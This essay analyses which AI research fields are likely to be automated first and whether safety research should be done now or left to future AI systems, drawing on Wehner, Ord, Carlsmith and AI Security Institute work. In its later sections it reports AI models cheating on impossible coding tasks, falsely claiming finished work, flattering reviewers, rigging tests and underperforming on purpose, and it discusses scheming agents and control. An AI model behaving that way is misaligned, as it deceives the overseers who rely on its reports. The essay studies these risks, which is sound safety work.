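The next table gives Wehner's result for every field, followed by two recalculations from his published scores, one without the compute property and one without feedback quality.

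| Field | What researchers in it do | Wehner's result | Without compute | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Build the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to work in steps | 7.35 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Make models cheaper to train and run | 7.09 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Data generation | Create and select training data | 6.22 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
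| Post-training | Improve the later training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills | 6.21 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Find out whether a model could help cause serious harm | 5.93 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| AI control | Limit the damage a model could do even if it were scheming | 5.78 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Interpretability | Study what goes on inside a model | 5.53 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Pre-training | Improve the methods for a model's first and largest round of training | 5.37 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
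| Scalable oversight | Find ways to supervise AI on work that people can't easily judge | 4.76 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Alignment theory | Work out in principle what an aligned system would be | 4.04 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| *Average of the five safety fields* | | 5.21 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| *Average of the five capabilities fields* | | 6.45 | 7.3 | 6.0 |

Wehner concludes that most capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable or cheaper rather than safer, will speed up before most safety research. Agent scaffolding ranks highest for early automation because its tasks are short, its feedback is clear, and commercial interest in it is strong. Alignment theory ranks lowest because it depends on insight and progress is very hard to judge.

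### Testing the model

Pre-training is the exception among the capabilities fields because it scores 2.12 on computing power. Excluding that property raises its overall score from 5.37 to about 6.7 and widens the gap between the two averages from 1.2 points to more than 3.

For someone choosing where to work, the results without the compute property are the better guide. Wehner was forecasting how much each field would speed up, and a shortage of processors limits that speed-up without making people more useful. For example, a pre-training group might have enough compute for twenty large experiments a month and agents that propose four hundred promising ones. The field moves at the pace of twenty experiments, so its speed-up looks modest. But a new researcher with another good idea adds almost nothing unless the idea is better than the twenty the group would have run anyway. Pre-training's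 low score therefore doesn't mean that the field will need people for longer.

The opposite mistake is possible with alignment theory. It needs hardly any computing power, so Wehner gives it a perfect 10 on that property, which accounts for about 72% of its weighted total. It scores 3 or less on everything else, and without the compute property its total drops to 1.6, far below any other field. Extra AI workers would help if they could do the work, but the other scores suggest that AI can't yet do much of it well.

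Feedback quality matters just as much to the result, since without it the averages are almost equal, at 5.9 and 6.0. The forecast that capabilities research will speed up first therefore depends heavily on the judgement that capabilities researchers can tell more easily when they have succeeded. Wehner confirmed in the comments that feedback quality influenced him the most. When one commenter suspected that scheming was driving the conclusion, Wehner replied that removing it wouldn't change the ranking of the two groups. This is correct, since the averages become 5.4 for safety and 6.3 for capabilities.

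The same commenter's more serious objection was about task length. Wehner scores the two groups almost equally on that property, but the commenter argued that this will change as models improve. Future systems might do well on tasks that take hours and still fail at tasks that take months. Researchers who want to make such a system more capable will have to measure it on tasks that long, so they will wait much longer to learn whether a change helped. Many alignment experiments would still work with tasks of minutes or hours. Alignment researchers have had to look for shorter substitutes from the start, because nobody can run the most natural test of whether an AI system would seize power, which is to give it the chance.

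Wehner was willing to defer to the commenter, who had more experience of this work, but asked why capabilities tasks should be longer and whether the argument covered every area. The commenter said it didn't, because researchers who make training cheaper can hold the model's ability constant and so don't have to measure it again, and pre-training researchers can already use how well a model predicts text as a quick substitute. The commenter also decided that the problem was one of feedback quality rather than task length.

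Some evidence already supports this objection. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring the best models has become difficult, as the commenter predicted.

To estimate the objection's effect, we can lower the feedback scores of the three affected fields (post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding) to 4, about the level of most safety fields. The capabilities average then falls from 6.45 to about 5.9, which is still above the safety average of 5.21, so the objection weakens Wehner's conclusion but doesn't overturn it.

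Slow feedback can also be reliable. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that companies can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, while people have to judge alignment for themselves and may be wrong. Revenue takes months, but low sales will eventually show that a product doesn't work. An alignment test might take an afternoon but falsely reassure people if the model has learned to pass it. Wehner's single score for feedback combines speed and reliability, which may diverge as models improve.

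Another commenter, Ben West, proposed adding to the model whether a field benefits from a large quantity of mediocre work. Mediocre ideas about pre-training are probably useless even in the thousands, but AI control researchers need attacks to practise against, so a thousand examples of an AI agent hiding a flaw in a program are useful to them even if an expert would spot every one. Wehner agreed that this property mattered and thought it would also favour tests for dangerous capabilities. AI control and dangerous-capability testing might therefore speed up sooner than his table suggests.

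The choice of fields also affects the result. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the capabilities fields all concern improvements to today's kind of language model and leave out work like the invention of the transformer, the design those models rely on. Wehner accepted this and said his forecast would be much less relevant if progress came from a different kind of system. The list also omits continual learning.

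### How much to trust the scores

All the scores are judgements by Wehner and three chatbots. He spent about a week on the project, skimming papers from each field and reading AI-written reports on its daily work. He chose his own ratings, then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for theirs. His rating counts for five-eighths of each score, and the chatbots' ratings make up the rest. The decimals come from this averaging, so the difference between interpretability at 5.53 and pre-training at 5.37 isn't meaningful. He also chose the weights, and warns that his conclusions are sensitive to them.

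Wehner cites Carlsmith as a source for the feedback property and gives that property one of the two largest weights in the model. We should therefore expect the model to agree with Carlsmith, so its agreement doesn't independently confirm Carlsmith's view.

Rating tasks by their features has a poor record. Owen reviewed earlier attempts to predict automation across the economy and found that such ratings, along with a method based on patents, explained perhaps 1% to 10% of later changes in hiring and wages. Hiring and wages depend on much besides what machines can do, so this isn't a direct test of whether the ratings identified the right tasks, but it is a reason not to choose a career based on a one-point difference in ratings.

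The top and bottom of the table are more reliable than the middle. Agent scaffolding is first or second in all three versions, and alignment theory is always among the bottom three. Interpretability is above pre-training in Wehner's version but well below it when compute is left out. The order may also matter less than it seems. Wehner notes that a large advance in AI could speed up every field at nearly the same time, and a student gains little by picking the last field to be automated if it is automated only six months after the first.

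A field's average can also hide large differences between its agendas. Defining what counts as a correct explanation of a model's behaviour is part of interpretability, but it is closer to alignment theory. If this agenda had alignment theory's scores for insight and feedback and interpretability's scores for everything else, its result would fall from 5.53 to about 4.3, or to about 2.8 without the compute property. These figures are only a rough illustration, but a student who looked up "interpretability" in the table would think this agenda was considerably easier to automate than it probably is.

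## Deciding whether to do the work now or leave it to later systems

A researcher who expects AI to take over most of her agenda in eighteen months could drop it, hurry to finish it, or do only the part that later systems will need. To choose, she has to estimate how much sooner her result would arrive if she started today, and whether anyone would benefit from having it sooner.

### What can wait

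The safety researcher Erik Jenner raised this problem about his own work on interpretability and mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks inside a model for signs that it is producing an answer for unusual reasons. He expected future AI to be able to do a good part of this research, and he thought it plausible that people could use those early systems safely without his results. If both were true, he argued, the work should wait until AI could speed it up.

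Deferring work makes sense only if later AI will speed it up a lot and the results aren't needed before then. AI may well speed up research on control evaluations, which test whether a developer's precautions would hold even if a model tried to get around them. But Jenner would do this research now, because developers need it to use the first capable systems safely. He would also start now on work that matters for aligning later systems if early AI is unlikely to speed it up much.

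His ideal project is hard to hand over to AI safely but lets AI do much more once people have finished it. His example is close to one of the three agendas above, defining what counts as a correct explanation of a model's behaviour. One proposed definition relies on causal scrubbing, which swaps out the internal activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. If researchers agreed on a test like this, AI systems could search for explanations that pass it. Some later research might not be safe to automate until people have done this groundwork.

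The first of Jenner's two reservations was that conceptual research is hard to do in isolation, so it may need some supporting experiments, even ones that AI could run more easily later. But he thought these would look quite different from experiments done for their own sake. A researcher trying to define what makes a good explanation might explain three tiny models by hand to see where her definition fails. If she wanted the explanations themselves, she might spend the same amount of time on one large model.

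He also distrusted his own forecasts of which research AI would automate early. He therefore suggested that the field's mix of projects should differ somewhat, but not extremely, from the mix it would choose if it ignored automation. Mathematics supports his caution, since the apparent gap between it and empirical machine learning nearly closed in half a year.

### A simple timing model

A small model can show how much an early start gains. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a project takes L months by hand, and that after A months AI arrives and makes the remaining work s times faster. A researcher who waits for the AI finishes after A + L/s months. If L is greater than A, a researcher who starts now still has L − A months of work left when the AI arrives, so she finishes after A + (L − A)/s months. Starting now therefore brings the result forward by

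A/s months.

In this comparison, a project would take a researcher L months, and an AI that arrives in A months could do the same work s times faster. If she starts now and the AI takes over partway through, the project finishes A/s months earlier than if she had waited, because the AI would have needed that long to do her share. If she finishes before the AI arrives, the gain is A − L + L/s months. The table assumes that automation arrives after 18 months.

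| Length by hand (L) | Speed-up (s) | Finished if started now | Finished if left until automation | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 10 | month 18.6 | month 20.4 | 1.8 months |
| 24 months | 2 | month 21 | month 30 | 9 months |
| 6 months | 10 | month 6 | month 18.6 | 12.6 months |
| 6 months | 2 | month 6 | month 21 | 15 months |

With a tenfold speed-up, eighteen months of work on the long project brings its result forward by less than two months, while six months of work on the short project brings its result forward by more than a year. But the case for deferral depends heavily on a large speed-up. The estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was only about 1.7, and at a factor of 2, the eighteen months of work brings the long project's result forward by nine months.

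The order of projects matters too. Suppose the researcher has one 24-month project and three six-month projects, and a tenfold speed-up arrives in month 18. If she does the long one first, it finishes in month 18.6 and the others follow in months 19.2, 19.8 and 20.4. If she does the short ones first, they finish in months 6, 12 and 18, and the long one finishes in month 20.4. Putting the long project last delays it by 1.8 months but delivers the short ones about 13, 8 and 2 months sooner. In a comment on Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Nikola Jurkovic similarly recommends delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering needs few resources compared with other kinds of work. The researcher can write a detailed plan for the long project in the meantime.

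Getting a result 1.8 months earlier can still matter, depending on when it will be used. If a company will choose its safety tests in month 19, a result in month 18.6 can influence the choice, but one in month 20.4 would come too late. If the company will choose in month 30, both results arrive in time, so starting early has no benefit.

Uncertainty about when automation will arrive favours starting now. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive after 6 months or after 30, which still averages 18. With a tenfold speed-up, starting the 24-month project now finishes it 0.6 months sooner than waiting would in the early case, and 8.4 months sooner in the late one. The average gain is 4.5 months, compared with 1.8 when automation was certain to arrive at 18 months. But these months may not be equally valuable. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering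 both the probability of each timeline and how much good a strategy could do in it. Half a month might matter a great deal if AI arrives early and a company is about to rely on the result, while eight months might matter little if nobody needs the result for years.

The model also leaves out the time it takes to hand a half-finished project over to an AI. If the researcher has to spend two months cleaning up her code and explaining undocumented decisions, the gain of 1.8 months disappears.

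### The same calculation for computers

Astronomers asked a similar question about buying computers. At the time, the computing power available at a given price was doubling every 18 months, the trend known as Moore's law. In a light-hearted paper, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when it would be quicker to wait for a faster machine. If a calculation would take N months on today's machine and the buyer waits w months, it finishes after

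w + N × 2^(−w/18) months.

The total time, including the wait, is shortest when the buyer waits w = 26 × ln(N/26) months, where N is the number of months the calculation would take on a computer bought today and 26 is the doubling time of 18 months divided by ln 2. If the calculation would take less than 26 months, the formula gives a negative wait, so the buyer should start at once. If it would take 41.2 months, the buyer should wait a year, buy a new computer and finish 26 months later, about three months sooner than by starting immediately.

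In this calculation, starting earlier can mean finishing later, because the buyer is stuck with the old machine. In the research model that never happens, because the researcher can switch to AI partway through. By starting early, she gives up only the other work she could have done in those months. Some research is closer to the astronomers' case, though. A team that builds a whole study around one model may have to start again to benefit from a better one. If research speed doubled every six months, such a study might finish sooner if the team waited, provided it would otherwise take more than about nine months (6/ln 2).

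*Simulations* (2012) describes the calculation as a race between a group that starts first and a group that waits for a faster computer. It calls the calculation very oversimplified and notes that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. The same warning applies to the assumed speed-up from AI. A researcher who defers a project because she expects AI to make it ten times faster will finish much later than planned if AI only makes it twice as fast.

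### What the model leaves out

The timing model assumes that the project is the right one. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord considered when people should work on threats to humanity's long-term future. He thought choosing the wrong project was the main mistake people would make when working early. Someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness, because the shape of a problem is harder to see from further away.

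Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later. Work that sets a better direction or increases the labour available later might be worth ten times as much if done early. These figures were guesses, and he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. A researcher looking eighteen months ahead should be better able to predict which problems will matter, although machine learning changes quickly enough that she could still choose the wrong one.

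Ord also gave reasons to start early, including self-improvement, because a skill learned sooner is useful for longer. In the timing model, the researcher who works for eighteen months gains only 1.8 months, but she may also learn to recognise misleading results, which will help her check AI-run research afterwards. A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* asked whether people should see current safety research as more about training researchers than about the knowledge it produces. The answer depends on whether the work teaches people to judge experiments or only to launch them.

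Another of Ord's reasons was what he called serial depth. Some research consists of stages that must be done in order. A thousand AI agents can run a thousand separate experiments at once, but they can't begin the fifth stage of an argument until someone has finished the fourth. The speed-up for such work may therefore be well below tenfold, which makes an early start more valuable. Ord was less certain of this than of his other points, and didn't know how many years ahead such work needed to start.

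Other people's work can also reduce the gain. In the table, starting the six-month project now brings its result forward by 12.6 months. If another group would have published the same result in month 12, the gain is only six months. Commenters on the Global Priorities Project's copy of Ord's essay disagreed about whether early researchers have an advantage. One argued that people who start before a field grows do a larger share of its work. Another replied that if they take the easiest problems, they leave harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects should cancel out. The second commenter made an exception for fields that grow because of earlier work, where early results also attract more researchers.

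Early mistakes can also spread. If a researcher publishes a flawed definition of a good explanation, AI systems might produce thousands of wrong explanations that satisfy it. Starting early would then have done harm, even though it counts as progress in the model. Publishing early does help if other people check the definition, because they have time to find the flaw before automated research relies on it.

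Finally, people sometimes make decisions that later research can't undo. In a 2025 analysis of which problems people can leave to later AI, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse observed that countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and that the last significant international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged. Advice that arrives after such an agreement may have little effect, however good it is. People can do the research sooner or postpone the decision. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would give people time to work out, with AI's help, how to govern space.

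### Work that later systems can build on

MacAskill and Moorhouse were responding to the argument that people should work only on alignment now and defer work on other problems. On this view, if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is aligned, it can solve the others. If it isn't, it will take over and those problems won't matter.

They accept part of this. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, for example, searching for drugs by hand has limited value, because it helps only until the AI arrives. But they point out that some problems will arise before AI can deal with them, and some opportunities to act will close. They add that work done now can change when AI becomes able to help, who has access to it, and what kind of help it gives. Collecting good data on a subject, or turning a vague problem into well-defined questions, could make AI useful for it sooner.

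Take the timing model's 24-month project again, with automation due in month 18 and a tenfold speed-up. Suppose that instead of starting the project, the researcher spends six months building a test that AI systems need before they can work on it. If the test brings automation forward to month 15, the project finishes in month 17.4, compared with month 18.6 if she had worked on it from the start, and she uses a third of the effort. Other projects that need the same test also benefit. The three-month gain is hypothetical, and a test that nobody uses would gain nothing, but enabling work doesn't have to bring automation forward by much to be better than doing the project by hand.

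Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends curating datasets for automating alignment research, and warns that some current work may become obsolete as AI labour becomes abundant. Another approach is to automate what current systems can do. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating a process that people designed from automating research itself, including coming up with the ideas. It argues that many safety processes are ready for automation today. It presents automating research itself with current AI as much more doubtful, but argues that people can prepare for systems that will do so.

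In March 2026 Africa reached a similar conclusion about funding. By their own description, three of the five research agendas his team was considering still lacked the right precise questions. One of his examples was deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. The task is to define it precisely enough that someone could write a test and be confident it measured the right thing. He recommended that funders stop paying people to carry out well-specified experiments and instead support those who can set directions, along with tools that let them use AI well.

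Some data also takes time to collect, however fast the researchers are. A commenter on Nesov's post gives the example of ageing research, where records that follow people over many years will be valuable to whatever AI eventually analyses them. The same applies to agents that learn on the job. An AI system in 2028 could analyse two years of records in an afternoon, but only if somebody had started keeping them in 2026. Records of obsolete models may be less useful than records of ageing people, so it makes sense to measure things that will still matter for later agents, such as how often an agent loses an earlier skill.

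### Unfinished research as instructions

Nesov argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can be worth pursuing. Some theoretical questions about agents and decisions might take people decades to answer, but if AI systems can do research within a few years, people can use partial work on those questions to direct the systems' research. Without that work, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to study. Today's research culture would therefore influence what the first AI researchers do.

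Somebody still has to give the agenda to an AI. Jurkovic argued that whether that happens would depend mostly on the leaders of AI companies, so researchers should make their agendas credible to them. John Wentworth disagreed because he expected at least one leading company to keep selling access to nearly its best models, which would let outsiders pursue whatever they liked. Others replied that companies have far more computing power and might stop offering their best models to the public. Anthropic has since used models in its own research that it never released, which somewhat supports the worry about access. Automation may reach researchers outside the companies later than the headlines suggest, which makes it more worthwhile for them to start now.

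Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, agreed that a half-finished paper is probably better than nothing. But he thought short timelines cut the usefulness of long-term research by about a factor of ten, because the same hours could go to safety work on existing systems or to policy. He also worried that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas, and suspected researchers who had already invested in long-term theory would be too quick to accept Nesov's argument. The factor of ten is no better supported than Ord's, but he is right that long-term research takes time from other useful work. Nesov shows that unfinished work can have some value, but not that it is the best use of the next year.

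Conceptual work can sometimes wait too. Carlsmith suggests that automated empirical research could later help people automate conceptual research safely. If so, people don't have to settle every conceptual question first. Defining a test that many experiments need is more urgent than working out a complete theory that no experiment depends on yet.

### Questions that may not yield in time

Direct research on some philosophical problems may make too little progress for its timing to matter. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2025) considers problems that would remain even if developers learned to align AI, such as how to treat AI systems that might have interests, or how to avoid serious moral mistakes. He argues that if transformative AI arrives within ten years, research won't solve these problems before then. Researchers can't tell how much progress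 they are making or how much work remains, and he points to similar philosophical problems on which people have made very little progress in 300 years. There are also several of these problems, and getting any one wrong could be catastrophic.

In the timing model, eighteen months of early work on a problem brings the solution forward by only 1.8 months if AI works ten times as fast as people. But if the problem would take people another 300 years, AI would still need 30 years at that speed, and would have to work 300 times as fast as people to finish within a year of arriving. It would also have to be good at philosophy, and Dickens doubts that developers can deliberately train AI for this, because people struggle to judge philosophical work at the highest level. He expects AI to be better at AI research than at philosophy, so superintelligence might arrive before anyone has the answers.

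Dickens considers three options: researching which strategy would work best, building human-level AI and getting its help before going further, and steering superintelligence towards solving the problems itself. On balance he favours pausing AI development, though he doubts that a pause is achievable. One reader, who studies how AI could concentrate wealth and power, also wanted a global pause but didn't know how to help bring one about, whereas research offered at least some actions to take. That is a reasonable basis for an individual's choice, even if Dickens is right that a pause would help most overall.

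Another commenter, calebp, objected that if people could solve these problems, human-level AI should be able to solve them too. That may be true, but people would still have to recognise a good answer and act on it. Dickens notes that factory farming continues even though moral philosophers nearly agree that it is wrong.

Nesov and Dickens both expect some important questions to remain open when capable AI arrives, but they disagree about whether to work on them now. The value of working now depends largely on whether people can recognise partial progress. A counterexample to a proposed theory of decision-making can save later researchers from pursuing a theory that fails, and others can check that it works. Another essay on what makes a mind matter morally might add an argument without ruling anything out. A researcher could test the value of her unfinished agenda by giving a current model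 the question with and without her notes, then asking colleagues to compare the answers without knowing which is which. If they see no difference, another year of similar notes is unlikely to give later systems much direction.

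## The argument for safety research

A researcher can leave a project to later AI systems only if she will be able to trust what they produce. In most fields she can learn whether to trust them as she goes, by checking early results and correcting the systems. Safety research is harder to leave to them, because part of its purpose is to establish whether people can trust AI systems with such work.

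The argument that human safety research will stay valuable depends on three claims. First, some safety results have to exist before AI systems take over the rest of the research, because people need grounds for trusting those systems. Second, people have to be able to judge these early results without relying on the systems, since a flawed system could produce false evidence that it is safe. Third, much of the work has no score that reveals failure, so people can't simply let the systems try and then correct their mistakes. If all three claims are true, human work on the early results keeps its value until the handover, however quickly AI speeds up the rest of machine learning.

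### Why some results have to come first

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* calls using AI for safety research a chicken-and-egg problem. It quotes Carlsmith's point that AI systems able to help much with safety would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so developers would already need a good deal of alignment to use them safely. The researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and no agreement on what would be good enough.

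Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), how a company might hand safety research over to AI agents. The company builds a series of agents. Human researchers and the current agent gather evidence about the next one and combine it into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys that agent, which then helps to assess its successor. People have to assess the first agent themselves because there is no earlier agent to help.

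Nobody can measure alignment directly by putting a powerful agent where it could do serious harm. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the real agent. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criterion of success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. A task that lacks a clear criterion can still be easy to supervise if human judgement of it is sound. For example, it is hard to define what a bus looks like in a picture, but people recognise buses reliably, so they can train a system to do it too.

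Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose people initially think an agent has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and ten papers each report a test that it passed. An honest agent would pass every test, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But the papers may all rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and if that theory is false, a scheming agent might pass all ten. The invented numbers below illustrate how much this matters.

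| Evidence | Chance that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | 0.1% |
| Ten papers relying on a theory with a 10% chance of being false | 9.2% |
| Twenty papers relying on the same theory | 9.1% |
| Ten papers, after other work cuts the theory's chance of being false to 1% | 1.1% |

Adding ten more papers barely changes the result compared with a good test of the theory they share. Automated research makes extra papers easy to produce, so a person can add more by finding and testing the assumption behind them than by writing another one.

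Human scientists make shared mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, and gave the idea up only after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't count on this kind of correction, because people might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. Carlsmith similarly argues that a company can try again if an AI's mistake ruins a training run, but may not get another chance if the mistake leaves a flaw in the case for a system's safety.

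Trial and error has worked better on today's models than this suggests. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes how Anthropic, where Leike leads alignment research, uses one AI agent to provoke misbehaviour in a model and another to judge the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned over six months in 2025, and fairly simple changes to the training data removed nearly all of one kind of misbehaviour. But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. Once they can't, improving a model would feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. The lack of a reliable score is therefore a bigger obstacle for future systems than for current ones.

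### Judging the research or the researcher

Carlsmith distinguishes judging research by the work itself (output-focused evaluation) from judging it by what produced it (process-focused evaluation). A physicist deciding whether to believe a string theory textbook could check its claims, or could look into its authors' reputations and the peer review.

Most real judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob couldn't have invented so much detail. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a reviewer usually has good reason to think that a colleague was trying to get a paper right. She has less evidence that an AI was trying to, so she has to check the AI's paper itself more thoroughly.

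Output-focused evaluation can fail even if the AI has no hidden goals. Carlsmith lists three ways:

- **Sycophancy:** the AI writes what suits its reviewers' biases, such as a paper that supports their favourite theory.
- **Reward hacking:** the AI cheats to get a good evaluation, perhaps by changing a test so that its program passes.
- **Cluelessness:** the reviewers can't tell what to think of the work.

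In some tests, AI models already try to cheat or falsely claim to have finished their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks make cheating more likely, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, and both companies have released newer models. The testers could recognise a false claim at once because they knew the tasks were impossible, but a reviewer of new research doesn't know in advance whether a claimed result is possible.

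Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. If developers reward work that reviewers approve of, the AI learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the others. It may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could infer the test's purpose from the name. Bowkis and colleagues expect such problems to make errors harder to spot in automated research than in human research. They argue for this but don't measure it, and the difference could be small for work that experts can still follow.

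Process-focused evaluation depends on how an AI's behaviour carries over from work people can check to work they can't. If people can mark physics problems only at the first two levels of difficulty, they can train an AI on level one and test it on level two. Good results are some evidence that it will cope with level three, but level three may require something new, and the AI may fail there without deceiving anyone. The training task may also be the wrong one. An AI that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests may still be bad at designing a better test, especially if the existing ones don't measure honesty well.

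Researchers try to strengthen output-focused evaluation with scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise work they would otherwise struggle to judge. They might break a question into smaller ones, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could assess new string theory this way. He thinks it's much easier to evaluate AI research at the level of top human experts than research far beyond that level. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, and that existing methods have no good way to combine answers that share uncertainties.

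### Where the argument fits best

The steps of the argument don't apply equally to every kind of safety research.

| Part of safety research | Do people need it before they trust AI researchers? | Is there a score that reveals failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | Some of it, perhaps not much | Rarely |
| Supervising systems better than their supervisors | Yes | Only where people can get the right answers |
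| Interpretability | Probably, at least in part | For some claims, but not for whole approaches |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Yes, to decide how to use and release a model | Often, but a low score can mislead |

Alignment theory has the weakest feedback. Much of it tries to express ideas like "agency" in mathematics. An AI may be able to prove theorems about the result, but Carlsmith observes that no proof can show that the mathematics captures the original idea. That makes human judgement hard to replace. However, Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI safety researcher without major theoretical advances of this kind. If he is right, much of alignment theory could wait until that system can help.

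The argument fits scalable oversight best, because people need these methods to judge AI systems that do research. But experiments on these methods do have scores. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. For example, researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from the much older GPT-2. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 80% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the weak model's answers. The method has then recovered 15 of the 20 points between the weak model's score and the strong model's best score, or 75% of the gap. AI systems can work to raise that percentage. But researchers need correct answers to calculate it, and the method is meant to supervise work for which nobody has them.

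Opinions differ on how easily interpretability research can be evaluated. Carlsmith notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is generally pessimistic about people's ability to judge alignment research, makes an exception for interpretability because people can see and verify the results. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research says in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that the field has struggled for years to work out how to evaluate entirely new approaches. Both can be right if Yudkowsky is referring to particular claims about a model, which experiments can check, and Hobbhahn to what counts as a correct explanation, which experiments can't settle. AI can increasingly run the experiments, so human effort is more likely to remain valuable for deciding what counts as a correct explanation.

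A company needs dangerous-capability tests before it decides how widely to release a model, but much of the work of making them looks easy to automate. Hobbhahn describes agents that maintain a million complex test scenarios around the clock while people decide which threats to test for. He thinks this could happen at least one generation of models before AI can automate AI research in general. Tests of ability may take longer to automate than tests of behaviour, because a weaker AI has to write problems that are hard enough for a stronger one. A model can also score low because it did badly on purpose or because the testers didn't get its best work out of it. People will therefore need to choose the threats and interpret the scores for longer than they need to write the test code.

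### What developers have said they could use

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) suggests research that outsiders could do now and that AI developers would find useful for making future systems safe. Members of the company's Alignment Science team each described problems they thought important. They didn't try to cover the whole field, and they included many directions they wanted to see progress in but lacked the capacity to pursue.

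The list includes better tests of what models can do and how well aligned they are, ways to find out why a model gave an answer, and research on when to believe the reasoning a model writes before answering. It also covers scalable oversight, ways to tell whether a model is being honest, defences against people who try to get around a model's safeguards, and ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Some entries concern preventing untrusted systems from doing serious harm even if they try.

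Some of these projects are already framed as tasks an AI could do. One is to create models with similar abilities but different personalities, then compare how they behave in many situations. People would have to choose the situations and decide which differences matter, but AI could do most of the rest. Other projects have no clear end point. For example, Anthropic asks what would make people comfortable deploying a model that could do great harm but generally avoids doing so in the laboratory. It admits that many of the relevant questions are vague or ill-defined, although deployment decisions might depend on them.

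The list is useful evidence of demand because it comes from people who would use the results, but it is weaker evidence that human work on every entry will stay valuable. The contributors chose problems that mattered to them and didn't claim that AI would be slow to solve them, and AI systems do far more research now than they did in 2025. When Anthropic gave automated researchers alignment problems to work on in 2026, it picked ones with public benchmarks. Hobbhahn recommends writing more lists like this so that people can hand the projects to AI as soon as it can do them. An outsider who wants to know whether her work on an entry is still needed could ask the company whether it would use the result, then give the entry to a current agent to see where it gets stuck.

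### Whether expert AI would make the work redundant

One objection in principle is that people will eventually no longer need to do safety research themselves. Leike argues that they don't have to align superintelligence, only build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. If people could have solved the remaining problems, that system could too, and much faster.

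In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the first AI people defer to might not have to be perfect, because if it is aligned and wise enough, it will make its successors more so, and they will do the same for theirs. He guesses that, given a good start, such systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over outside threats, but he is much less sure how good a start they need. On this view, most safety research that isn't needed for the first handover has little lasting value.

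The reply is that someone has to establish that the system is good enough, and the system can't do this by assessing itself. An older system could help, but then people need grounds for trusting that one. *Automation collapse*, by Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, argues that if people rely on experiments to validate automated alignment research, they will still have to do the safety assurance work, much as they would for human-written methods.

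Greenblatt's plan includes a lot of this work. Developers would first rule out scheming and other reasons why tests of a system's behaviour might badly mislead them. They would then build tests of its alignment and abilities, and improve the system without merely teaching it to pass them. Some of the tests would have to show that good behaviour carries over to work nobody can check. He expects people to need at least a few months to make the handover safe, so the process may finish only slightly sooner with a system that works 500 times as fast as a person than with one that works 20 times as fast. By the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, a method that shortens the human checking is more valuable than speeding up the AI further.

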